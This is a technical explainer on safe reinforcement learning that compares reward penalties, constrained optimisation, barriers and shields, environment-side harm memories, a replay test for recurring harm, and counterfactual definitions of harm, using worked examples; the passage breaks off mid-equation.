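# Safe reinforcement learning by modifying the environment: harm memory, transition reweighting and restricted access to dangerous states

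## What it means to change the environment instead of the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings respond and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and recommendation systems.

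Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that may cause damage while pursuing reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as reward maximisation extended to systems whose actions must also respect hard constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements. A designer can make an agent safer by changing the reward, so that damage counts against the agent, or by changing how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so that damage becomes difficult or impossible to cause. Parents do both when they scold a child for playing near the stairs and also fit a gate.

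### States, actions and the transition kernel

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard model. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes its present situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each available action. The transition kernel, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. P0 is the unmodified kernel.

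States, actions, rewards and kernel make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The requirement can easily fail when the environment holds records that the agent never sees, because the observable state, the part of the situation that the agent does see, may then omit something that affects the next transition.

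The return is the total reward over a run. The task return is the total reward from the assigned task, excluding any safety penalties.

Take a warehouse robot at a junction. Each step costs it 1, and reaching the goal earns it 10. The short route takes one step and leads to the goal with probability 0.7; with probability 0.3 it leads into a spill zone, which ends the run. The long route takes five steps and always reaches the goal. The expected returns are

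- short route: −1 + 0.7 × 10 = 6
- long route: −5 + 10 = 5

So a robot that maximises return takes the short route, and about three runs in ten end in the spill. The spill zone is a harmful state, meaning that visiting it causes damage, but the reward doesn't reflect that damage. A robot that ends up there loses only the reward of 10 it would have received at the goal.

### Putting a price on harm

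If the designer subtracts a penalty c whenever the robot enters the spill, the short route is worth 6 − 0.3c and the long route is still worth 5. The robot therefore switches to the long route once c exceeds 3.33. With a penalty of 2, the short route is still worth 5.4, so the robot enters the spill as often as before.

The threshold depends on facts that the designer may not know. If the long route took eight steps instead of five, the penalty would have to exceed 13.33. Rarer harms also require larger penalties. If the chance of a spill were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the short route would be worth 8.5 before the penalty, and the robot would avoid it only if the penalty exceeded 70.

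Instead of guessing the price, the designer can fix the tolerable amount of harm and let training find the price. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost C(s, a) and a budget b, and it asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within b. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the common way of solving it, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ as the price:

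max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) − λ ( Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) − b ) ]

π is the policy, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards and costs count for less (at the junction γ is 1). The agent trains on R − λC as though it were an ordinary reward, while a separate update raises λ when the cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below. The same paper cites a theorem that constrained decision processes have no duality gap, which means the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal value. It concludes that the procedure converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data.

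At the junction, let a spill cost 1 and let the budget be 0.1 spills per run. The best permitted policy takes the short route on one run in three, for an expected cost of 0.1 and a return of 5.33. The two routes tie at λ = 3.33, where the priced problem is worth 5 + 3.33 × 0.1, also 5.33, so there is no gap, as the theorem implies. But because the routes have equal priced reward at that λ, maximising it doesn't determine how often the robot should take the short one. A robot that maximises the priced reward always takes the short route when λ is just below 3.33 and always takes the long route when λ is just above it. Each update made on the short route raises λ in proportion to 0.2, and each one made on the long route lowers it in proportion to 0.1, so λ hovers around 3.33 and the robot switches back and forth. Spills average out at the budget over the whole of training, but at any given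 moment the robot is either well over the budget or well under it. With a budget of zero, λ could only rise, and the robot would eventually settle on the long route.

Real training makes the same difficulty worse, because policies take time to respond when the multiplier changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the usual multiplier update acts as integral control, responding to the accumulated amount by which the constrained quantity exceeds its limit. The multiplier therefore overshoots, and the agent violates its constraint during training. They add terms for the current excess and for how fast the constrained quantity is changing. This helped, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still find oscillations and frequent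 violations with both the original and corrected methods. Using a different controller for the multiplier, they report 74% fewer violations in the best case.

Better controllers may well shrink these swings further, but they would still only adjust a penalty. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026), which proposes environments that record where harm occurred, starts from the limitation that a penalty changes the objective but leaves the transition probabilities P0 unchanged.

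### Closing the route instead

Now leave the reward alone and put a barrier across the short route. The robot takes the long route, earns 5 and never spills.

| Measure | Value of short route to the robot | Value of long route | Route taken | Task return | Chance of spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | short | 6 | 0.3 |
| Penalty of 2 | 5.4 | 5 | short | 6 | 0.3 |
| Penalty of 4 | 4.8 | 5 | long | 5 | 0 |
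| Barrier | closed | 5 | long | 5 | 0 |

The last two rows agree on everything that an observer of the trained robot could measure. What separates them is reachability, the probability, or bare possibility, of arriving at a given state from the present one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as a maximum over policies:

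R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γ_r^N ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor that makes slow arrivals count for less. With γ_r = 1 the formula reduces to the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches y. Under the penalty of 4, the trained robot's own chance of reaching the spill is 0, but the maximum over policies is still 0.3. An untrained robot can get there, and so can one that learned the wrong thing, or one that goes on learning after somebody has deleted the penalty. Under the barrier the maximum is 0, whatever the robot has learned.

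The barrier has its own drawbacks. Suppose the staff mop up the spill. The short route is then worth 9, and a penalty on spills no longer costs a robot that takes it anything, so a robot that is still learning can discover the improvement. The barrier holds it to 5 until someone takes the barrier away. The figure of 5 also assumes that the robot responds to the closure. A robot with a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change, might simply keep driving at the barrier, paying 1 per step and never arriving. Either the barrier diverts the robot onto the long route or the robot has to learn again. (A milder measure, transition reweighting, would leave the short route open and make the spill a less probable result of taking it.)

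Reachability can also enter the objective, which is easy to confuse with changing the kernel. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that walks around a vase in its path but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. They subtract a penalty for relative reachability from the reward. This penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder each has become to reach than it would have been from a baseline state, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step. In a small grid world where a box blocks the way, pushing the box into a corner closes off more states than pushing it aside, so the penalty favours the safer push. It produced near-optimal behaviour with every baseline they tried there, while a cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed with all of them. The exact measure compares all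 pairs of states, which they say is intractable beyond grid worlds. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) add that finding the baseline requires a known causal model. They instead use random behaviour to learn which transitions are hard to reverse, and penalise those. Both methods leave the kernel at P0 and penalise the agent for what it does to its own future options. They discourage the agent from closing off states, whereas a person puts up a barrier in order to close one off.

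### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. For a robot, this includes its motors and sensors. It also includes the computation of its reward, so adding a penalty is, strictly speaking, a change to the environment too. The relevant contrast here is between changing the reward function and changing the transition kernel, both of which are parts of the environment.

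The rule leaves much freedom in where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. In an exercise on driving, Sutton and Barto point out that the actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles or choices of where to go, and they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a game-playing agent whose designers shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. The shrinking step can count as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The optimal value function, which gives the best return obtainable from each state and action, generally differs between the two descriptions, but many learning algorithms behave identically under both. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue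 that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. One of their examples is Niels Bohr's person with a stick, where the stick may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

For safety the important case is a filter on actions. Imagine a piece of software between the robot's policy and its wheels that replaces "short" with "long" at the junction. Write f(s, a) for the action that the filter passes on. From the policy's side the kernel has become

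P(s′ | s, a) = P0(s′ | s, f(s, a))

and choosing "short" now starts a safe five-step trip. A warehouse manager who thinks of the filter as part of the robot will say that the floor is the same as ever and the robot has grown more careful. Both descriptions predict the same movements. A shield, such as the one that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place between agent and environment, therefore counts as a change to the environment when the agent is the learned policy, and that is the convention to keep in mind.

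Such changes still differ under the convention. A filter can only replace one available action with another, so it cannot bring about an outcome that no action could produce under P0. For example, mopping lets the robot reach the goal in one step with certainty, which no filter can do.

### Who can change a kernel

The owner of a simulator has the most control over the environment, because the kernel is code that the owner can rewrite freely. Platform owners have the next most control. Hiremath names recommendation engines, network routers, warehouse controllers and digital twins (software replicas of physical systems) as settings where a central component controls routing or exposure. An agent on such a platform may choose to promote an item, but the platform determines how many people the item reaches and can lower that number without changing the agent.

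The operator of a building or a road has fewer options, but can still use doors, gates, one-way corridors and signals. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) formalises this kind of control by giving the decision process parameters that someone can set. In one of its examples, a planner changes traffic-light timings or the direction of streets to shorten drivers' journeys. The stated benefits are better performance and faster learning. Safety also requires that the agent cannot undo the restrictions. *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* (2019) notes that either an external supervisor or the agent itself may do the configuring, and that the control may be only partial. Letting the agent configure the environment is harmless when the aim is a shorter journey, but if the robot can raise the barrier at the junction, the reachability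 of the spill returns to 0.3.

Hiremath acknowledges that the proposal cannot alter physics, and adds that in a physical system with no platform in between, it becomes an external safety controller. It can then act only through the available channels of intervention, such as constraints on actions or a supervisor's override. The warehouse operator can close the corridor, cap the robot's speed or have the oil mopped up, but cannot change how well rubber grips an oily floor.

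## Why the same harm can return after a penalty fades

Suppose an agent chooses which videos a platform promotes. A misleading video brings clicks at once and complaints much later. When the complaints arrive, a penalty makes such videos less attractive, and the agent promotes fewer of them. The complaints stop and the penalty falls. The next time the video turns up in a similar context, it may spread as far as it did before. Hiremath calls this replay, meaning the recurrence of a harmful chain of events when the same trigger returns. (It has nothing to do with "experience replay", the reuse of stored experience during training.)

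In Hiremath's model the harm signal at time t depends on the states and actions of the previous D steps, so nothing registers during the first D steps. The signal feeds a penalty p, which shrinks towards a floor p_min whenever no harm is arriving:

p_{t+1} − p_min ≤ β (p_t − p_min), with 0 < β < 1

With β = 0.9 and a floor of zero, a penalty of 10 falls to 1.2 or less after 20 quiet steps.

The Lagrange multiplier λ also fades by design, since it falls whenever the cost is below the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier switches abruptly between zero when the mean cost is below the budget and its maximum when the cost is above it. The paper proposes a smoother rule that can keep the penalty positive while the policy is within budget, if the policy's most rewarding runs are still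 costly enough. But this rule also depends on current behaviour, so the penalty is zero once none of the current runs causes harm. The ordinary multiplier fades because the designer's budget tolerates some harm, and it would never fall if the budget were zero.

### Harm that returns through learning

A falling penalty matters only if it changes what the agent does, which happens while the agent is still learning. For example, the robot at the junction goes back to the short route once λ drops below 3.33.

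A learning agent can also return to harm while the penalty stays constant. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. As such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of the catastrophe become an ever smaller share of its training data. The network forgets them, and the agent can start causing the catastrophe again. This happened even on a toy problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions. The researchers trained a second network on a permanent store of dangerous states to predict imminent catastrophe, and used its predictions as a penalty. On the toy problems, agents with the second network learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely.

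*Trial without Error* (2017) separates forgetting from randomness in the agent's choices, using the game of Pong with one zone declared catastrophic. A blocker intercepted the agent's catastrophic actions, and the experimenters counted the attempts. While learning continued, the agent made 0.012 attempts per episode when it sampled its actions at random from its policy, and 0.079 when it always took the action its policy rated highest. With learning switched off, the rates were 0.003 and 0. Although the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still swung between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 as training continued.

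Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Hazard Compression*, agents trained partly on synthetic experience from a generative model. A Lagrangian penalty removed dangerous transitions from the stored experience, and the model's score for representing them fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. Keeping rare dangerous events in a separate store raised the score to 8.6% and cut constraint violations by 99.8% on a locomotion task. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), three constrained methods reduced cost, but agents trained with them forgot more of what they had learned as the environment changed.

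### Two exposures with a quiet period between them

Hiremath rules out learning altogether by freezing the policy. The test, called the Replay Suppression Diagnostic, has three phases:

1. **Exposure.** The tester picks a stimulus, such as one video, activates it in a standard visible state x* and runs the system. Delayed harm may arrive during this phase.
2. **Decay.** The tester switches the stimulus off and lets the system run for a period fixed in advance.
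3. **Replay.** The tester returns the visible state to x*, wipes the agent's memory and activates the same stimulus again.

The environment's own memory persists through all three phases. It might consist of incident logs, throttling records or the state of a safety filter. In Hiremath's experiments, the phases last 500, 200 and 500 steps, and harm registers 50 steps after its cause.

If the second cascade is smaller, learning cannot explain the difference, because the policy is frozen. The agent also cannot remember the first cascade, because its memory is wiped, including any stored in the internal state of a recurrent network. The second run is no easier, because it repeats the same stimulus and starting state. Apart from chance variation between runs, the difference must therefore come from a change in the environment.

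Recurring triggers are common on real platforms. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) followed popular image memes on Facebook through 2014 in *Do Cascades Recur?* and found that 59% had more than one burst of sharing, with a mean of 32 days between the first and second bursts. The share was 40% among memes that first appeared that year. The study covered popular memes in general, so these figures measure how often triggers return, not how often harm does.

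The same data show how hard it is to match two exposures outside a simulator. Very large first bursts made later ones less likely because they had already reached most of the people who might have shared the image. An exhausted audience is a form of environmental memory not designed for safety, but it would make the second cascade smaller, which would look like successful suppression. Hiremath acknowledges that the test matches only the features a platform uses to serve content, not hidden facts about users. A tester therefore needs a comparison run with the safety mechanism off, which Hiremath includes.

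The tester must also decide what counts as the same stimulus. Cheng and colleagues found that individual copies of an image recurred in 18% of cases, far less often than the content did, because people kept uploading new copies. Hiremath allows the stimulus to be a single item or a cluster of items.

### Measuring the second cascade

Hiremath runs the test on graphs, where activity spreads from node to node much as a video spreads from user to user. Reach(t) is the number of active nodes at time t. The main measure is the re-amplification gain, or RAG:

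RAG = (peak Reach during replay) / (peak Reach during exposure + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two further ratios add up activity over time instead of taking the peak:

AUC-R = (sum of Reach(t) over replay) / (sum of Reach(t) over exposure + ε)

SM-R = (sum of Sens(t) over replay) / (sum of Sens(t) over exposure + ε)

Sens(t) counts only the active nodes in the part of the graph the experimenter marked as sensitive. Suppose the reach is 10, 40, 40, 10 in the first run and 5, 40, 5, 0 in the second. The gain is 1 because the peaks are equal, but AUC-R is 0.5. If the sensitive nodes contribute 20 to the total in each run, SM-R is 1, and the whole reduction happened outside the sensitive part of the graph.

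All three measures compare one exposure with another, so they do not measure the amount of harm. Here are three imaginary systems:

| System | Sensitive exposure, first run | Sensitive exposure, second run | SM-R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Policy trained to avoid the harm | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Environment that keeps a record of harm | 100 | 33 | 0.33 | 133 |

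The system with the best SM-R causes thirteen times as much harm as the policy trained to avoid harm, which gets the same SM-R as a system with no safeguard. The exception is a policy that never activates a sensitive node. Its SM-R is 0 because the numerator is zero and only ε remains in the denominator. One sensitive activation in each run would bring its SM-R back to nearly 1.

Averaging such ratios also biases the result upwards. If the peak is 50 or 100 with equal probability, independently in each run, the second run is no worse on average than the first, but the four equally likely ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 0.5, which average 1.125. Hiremath's formal definition of suppression avoids this problem by comparing the expected size of the second cascade with the expected size of the first. In the reported gains, however, a system without any suppression should still score slightly above 1.

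### The no-go theorem

Hiremath proves that under certain conditions the second cascade cannot be smaller on average. Write x_t for the visible state, a_t for the action, z for the stimulus and ξ_t for the environment's hidden memory. The main condition is

P(x_{t+1} | x_t, ξ_t, a_t; z) = P0(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t) for every ξ_t

The environment may keep records, but they must not affect what happens next. The policy must also be frozen, with its own memory reset before each run. By the theorem, the exposure and replay runs then have the same probability distribution over whole sequences of states and actions. Any measure computed from a run, including its peak reach, therefore has the same expected value in both.

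Both runs start in x* with the agent's memory blank, so the frozen policy chooses the first action with the same probabilities in both. For any given action, the kernel P0 gives the same next-state probabilities in both runs, so they have the same distribution of histories after one step. The agent builds its memory only from the history since the reset, so the same history produces the same memory in both runs, and the policy again chooses the next action with the same probabilities. By induction, the two runs have the same distribution of histories after every later step.

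At the junction, a robot that takes the short route has a 0.3 chance of entering the spill on each of two runs. It may well enter the spill on one run and not the other. The theorem establishes only that the chances are equal, because a frozen policy and an unchanged floor don't guarantee the same outcome.

It follows that if a measure has a different expected value in the second run, either the agent chose actions with different probabilities in the same visible situation, or the kernel was different.

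The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, since repeating a random process from the same start under the same rules gives the same distribution. It is useful mainly to experimenters, who can use it to narrow down the cause of an observed difference.

The proof assumes that the visible state contains everything, apart from the action, that affects the next visible state. In Hiremath's graph experiments, however, the visible state consists of summaries such as the number of active nodes, their centre and their spread. Two sets of active nodes can have the same summaries but produce different cascades. The proof still works if its state includes the full set of active nodes, but then the reset must restore that set, not just the summaries.

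### Preventing the harm both times

Penalties can still prevent harm. A robot trained with a penalty of 4 takes the long route and has no chance of a spill in either run. This agrees with the theorem because the two runs are identical. In the Pong experiment, the experimenters recorded no catastrophic attempts when learning was switched off and the agent always took its highest-rated action.

The theorem also does not depend on the penalty fading. An ordinary frozen policy does not take the current penalty as an input, so deleting the penalty after training would not change the policy's actions. If the policy causes harm in both runs, it would have done so with the penalty still at full strength. Hiremath accepts that constrained methods can learn to avoid delayed harm, so the defensible claim is only that they leave the kernel unchanged.

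Hiremath also argues that methods with a stationary kernel can suppress replay through persistent avoidance. But such a policy avoids the danger during the first exposure too, so both cascades shrink and their ratio stays at 1. The same is true of a shield with a fixed rule, because the policy faces the same filtered kernel in both runs. Yet Hiremath reports a gain of 0.78 for a shield, which the theorem cannot explain if the rule stayed fixed.

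### Policies that can read the record

The agent's actions can change between runs only if the policy receives information that survives the reset. For example, a board at the junction could show whether a spill has occurred, and the robot could be trained to take the long route if it has. The chance of a spill in the first run is 0.3. The robot takes the short route again only if the first run had no spill, so the chance of a spill in the second run is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This is 30% lower than in the first run, even though the policy is frozen and the floor has not changed.

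This matters for one of Hiremath's comparisons, in which a policy called PM-ST can read the environment's harm trace and scar, its fading and lasting records of harm, while the kernel stays at P0. These records survive the reset, so the policy can change its actions in response to them, as the corollary explicitly allows. The theory therefore does not rule out suppression, although Hiremath argues that it predicts none. Only an experiment can show whether PM-ST suppresses replay, because that depends on what the policy learned in training.

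The record that a policy reads can be the penalty itself. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that a trained agent will do this. They therefore train a policy that takes the weights, called multipliers, as inputs, and keep updating them after training has ended. A region's multiplier rises when the agent has neglected that region, so the agent goes there, and falls when the agent has spent more than the required time there, so the agent leaves. They prove, under standard assumptions, that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one.

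If a designer used this method to limit harm, the harm would return under a frozen policy as the penalty faded. The robot at the junction would keep switching routes as λ crossed 3.33, as it did in training, and spills would average no more than the budget. Each return to the short route would be intended, since the guarantee covers only the average. Hiremath's test would probably detect this replay however the tester classified λ, because the tester resets λ before the second exposure if it counts as the agent's memory, and λ will have faded by then if it counts as the environment's, provided the quiet period is long enough.

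Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the multiplier as part of the state, and any record of harm can be treated the same way. Hiremath notes that the kernel is stationary again once the state includes the harm trace and scar. Both exposures then follow the same transition rule but start from different states, because the reset restores x* but not the records. Whether the kernel has changed therefore depends on whether the records count as part of the state.

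The test erases the agent's memory but keeps what the environment has stored, so an agent gets credit for remembering the first accident only if that memory is stored outside the agent. This is a fair model of a recommender that starts every session with no memory, or of a warehouse that replaces its robots' software and keeps its incident log, but a poor model of a robot that runs continuously and still remembers last week's spill.

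## How an environment can keep a memory of harm

In Hiremath's method, the environment keeps two numbers for every region. The harm trace G rises when harm occurs and fades within a few dozen steps. The scar H grows only while the trace is above a threshold, and in the basic version it never shrinks. The environment uses both numbers to make marked regions harder to enter.

### Regions, delays and the two records

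A region map ρ assigns each state to one of R regions. In a warehouse a region might be a stretch of floor, and on a video platform it might be a cluster of similar videos. The simplest rule for the trace of region r is

G_{t+1}^r = (1 − φ) G_t^r + α c_t · 1{ρ(x_t) = r}

where φ is the fade rate, c_t is the harm signal at time t, and α sets how much of the signal enters the trace. The last factor is 1 if the system is in region r and 0 otherwise.

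When harm is noticed late, this rule marks the wrong place. If a robot cracks a crate in an aisle and the staff notice while the robot is charging, the rule marks the charging dock. Hiremath therefore adds a delay buffer, a list of recent states that the environment can use to look up where the system was when it caused the harm.

In the graph experiments every node is its own region. Let n be the number of sensitive nodes that were active 50 steps ago, the length of the delay. The harm signal is

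c_t = min(0.1 n, 1)

and the environment divides it equally among those n nodes. For each of them

G_{t+1}^r = (1 − φ) G_t^r + α c_t / n

while every other trace simply fades. The ordinary nodes through which the cascade reached the sensitive part receive no share.

The scar then follows

H_{t+1}^r = H_t^r + η max(0, G_t^r − τ)

where τ is the threshold and η is the rate of scarring. A slow-decay variant replaces H_t^r on the right with δ H_t^r, for some δ between 0.95 and 0.999, so that a region recovers if no new harm arrives.

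### What the published settings imply

Hiremath sets φ = 0.1, α = 0.5, τ = 0.3 and η = 0.05. The consequences below are calculated from the equations, assuming that the same n sensitive nodes stay active throughout. Hiremath does not report them.

A trace G settles when the amount that fades each step equals the amount injected, so 0.1G = 0.5c/n, or G = 5c/n, where c is the signal and n is the number of nodes sharing it. For n up to 10, c is 0.1n, so every trace settles at 0.5. Above 10, c stays at 1 and the traces settle at 5/n, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3 only if n is 16 or fewer.

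| Active sensitive nodes | Settled trace per node | Scar growth per step | Scar after 500 steps of harm signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 0.417 | 0.0058 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.313 | 0.0006 | 0.29 |
| 17 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 |
| 37 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| 62 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |

Sensitive nodes make up 15 to 25% of each graph (37 to 62 nodes in a graph of 250). A cascade that keeps all of them active leaves no scar anywhere, while one that keeps a single node active leaves a scar of 4.8 there. This seems backwards for a safety record, and it happens because the signal is capped and divided among the nodes. Without the cap, every trace would settle at 0.5 regardless of how wide the cascade was.

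Real cascades move, but a similar limit applies to them. Each step adds at most 0.5 to the traces' total and removes a tenth of it, so the total can't exceed 5, and at most 16 nodes can be above the threshold at once. A moving cascade could still scar more than 16 nodes by staying long enough in one place after another. A node whose trace starts at zero needs at least nine consecutive steps of harm signals to cross the threshold. Hiremath's plot shows the total scar rising during the first exposure, so some cascades must have been narrow enough to scar nodes, at least for a while.

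The scars matter because the traces don't last until the second exposure. A trace halves about every 6.6 steps. If activity stops when the tester switches the stimulus off at step 500, the last harm signals arrive around step 550, and the second exposure begins at step 700. By then a trace of 0.5 has fallen below one ten-millionth. New traces cannot form during the first 50 steps of the second exposure, because the new harm has not registered yet. They form later, as they did during the first exposure, so any systematic difference between the two exposures must come from the scars, and after a steady cascade of 17 or more sensitive nodes there would be none.

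The slow-decay variant works only if δ is near the top of its range. With δ = 0.999, a scar halves in about 693 steps, and a node from the first row of the table would start the second exposure with a scar of about 3.3. With δ = 0.95, a scar halves in 14 steps, and the same node's scar would be about 0.0001. Hiremath reports a re-amplification gain of 0.38 with slow decay, against 0.33 with permanent scars, so the slow-decay result presumably used a δ close to 0.999.

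### When the record is wrong

A fixed delay buffer works if harm takes a fixed, known time to appear. If complaints took 60 steps to arrive and the buffer looked back 50, the environment would mark whatever was active ten steps after the cause. Hiremath suggests spreading the attribution over several regions, raising the threshold and logging which regions received a share of the harm. The first two measures make harmless regions less likely to be scarred, but they do the same for harmful regions. Under the published settings, a threshold of 0.5 would prevent all node-level scars. Logging does not have this side effect, but someone has to read the logs and know what actually caused the harm.

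The harm signal may be biased, for example if a group of users files complaints against every video on a topic they dislike. One false signal adds at most 0.05 to a node's trace, so the threshold filters out brief errors but not steady ones. If the whole topic is one region and receives the entire signal, a constant false signal of 0.07 makes the trace settle at 0.35, and the scar grows for as long as the complaints continue. Hiremath warns that such records could entrench discrimination or be used for censorship, and proposes requiring several signals to agree before a scar grows, bounding each injection, auditing the signals for demographic and topical bias, and keeping a trail that lets people reverse mistakes. Agreement helps only when the signals' errors are independent, and a campaign that produces complaints can also produce closed accounts. Bounding the injections slows the growth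 of a false scar but does not stop it.

The size of the regions involves a trade-off. If the 250-node graph is divided into ten regions, each a community of 25 nodes, ten active sensitive nodes in one community produce a single trace of 5 and the scar grows by 0.235 per step, so wide cascades leave a large record. But the scar applies to all 25 nodes, including those that never contributed to any harm. Small regions avoid this spillover, but few incidents occur in each one. A scar on one copy of a misleading image also has no effect on the next copy that somebody uploads.

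In continuous or very large state spaces, separate numbers for every region become impractical. Hiremath proposes a smooth scar instead,

H(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i)

in which each past incident x_i, with weight a_i, raises the scar at nearby states by an amount that falls with distance. This removes the sharp boundaries, but someone still has to choose how quickly k falls, and that is the choice between large and small regions again. A neural network trained to predict the scar would have to learn the same thing from a limited number of incidents.

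A permanent scar can also outlast the danger. Safe crossings never lower it, because the equation for H has no term for good outcomes. Hiremath's remedies are slow decay, time-limited restrictions, periodic re-evaluation and manual override. Slow decay reopens the region on a schedule, whether or not the danger has passed. The restriction also has to last longer than the gap between triggers. For the memes that Cheng and colleagues followed, that gap averaged about a month, so a one-week restriction could easily expire before it was needed. Re-evaluation gives better information, but it requires sending traffic back into a region that may still be dangerous.

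### What should count as harm

Hiremath's signal counts active sensitive nodes but does not measure whether things would have gone better without the agent. This would be a serious defect for some uses. For example, a memory that counted deaths would record the most harm in the intensive care unit, because the sickest patients are there.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, so a record of deaths would count equally against both treatments. But the harsh treatment kills some patients who would have survived without it (10% of all those treated), while the mild treatment kills none.

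Their definition compares what happened with what a default action ā would have produced:

h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken in context x, y is the outcome, Y_ā is the outcome under the default, and U is the welfare of the person affected. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default, counting cases where they would have been worse off as zero. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the mild treatment has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while the harsh one has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximizes only expected welfare has no reason to prefer either.

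An environment could feed h into its traces in place of c_t. The difficulty is that nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions and make this problem explicit. Their harm rate is the probability that an action gives a person a worse result than a reference action would have given. Under their Gaussian model it is

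HR = Φ( (m′ − m) / s ), with s² = σ² + σ′² − 2κσσ′

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, m′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is the correlation between a person's two possible outcomes. Suppose a treatment raises the mean outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then about 1% if κ is 0.9, 24% if κ is 0, and 30% if κ is −0.9. The data cannot reveal κ, so they cannot distinguish a treatment that harms one patient in a hundred from one that harms nearly a third. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of values.

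The owner of a simulator can rerun the same cascade with the same random numbers but without the stimulus, and count only the extra damage the stimulus caused. A real platform can withhold a video from a random group of users, but that measures only the average effect, which was identical for the mild and the harsh treatment.

The choice of default also matters. *Do no harm* (2024) uses a safe alternative policy as the default, so that a learner is penalized only for violations it caused. This helps when the learner starts where some violation is unavoidable. In simulations of a rover on uncertain road friction and of parking a tractor with a trailer, this training produced safer policies than ordinary constraints did. In a harm memory, the same rule would keep a region from being marked as harmful just because agents tend to arrive there when a violation is already unavoidable.

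Cascades create a further problem for such comparisons. Suppose two active neighbours would each have activated a sensitive node on its own. Removing either one changes nothing, so the simple comparison attributes no harm to either. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) criticises the standard account for relying on this test and for having no default level of welfare, and bases its own definition on a broader notion of causation. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) turns that definition into an amount. Harm is the lower of the default welfare and the welfare under the alternative, minus the actual welfare, with negative results counted as zero. If a video leaves a user at 6 when another would have left them at 9, and the default is 5, the harm is zero, whereas comparing the two videos directly would give a harm of 3.

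Richens and colleagues hold that such puzzles are familiar problems about causation, and that a formal causal analysis can resolve them within their own approach. In practice, this disagreement may matter less than the amount of computation required. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* says that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but that real models will probably have few variables. A cascade over 250 nodes has many variables. Counting sensitive nodes is crude, but a platform can do it at every step.

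### Memories kept inside the agent

An agent can keep its own record of danger and leave the environment alone. The catastrophe-predicting network in the "intrinsic fear" method of Lipton and colleagues is one such record. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the last k states go into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. The network F trains on equal numbers from each and estimates the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within k steps. The agent's learning target then becomes

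r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − μ F(s′)

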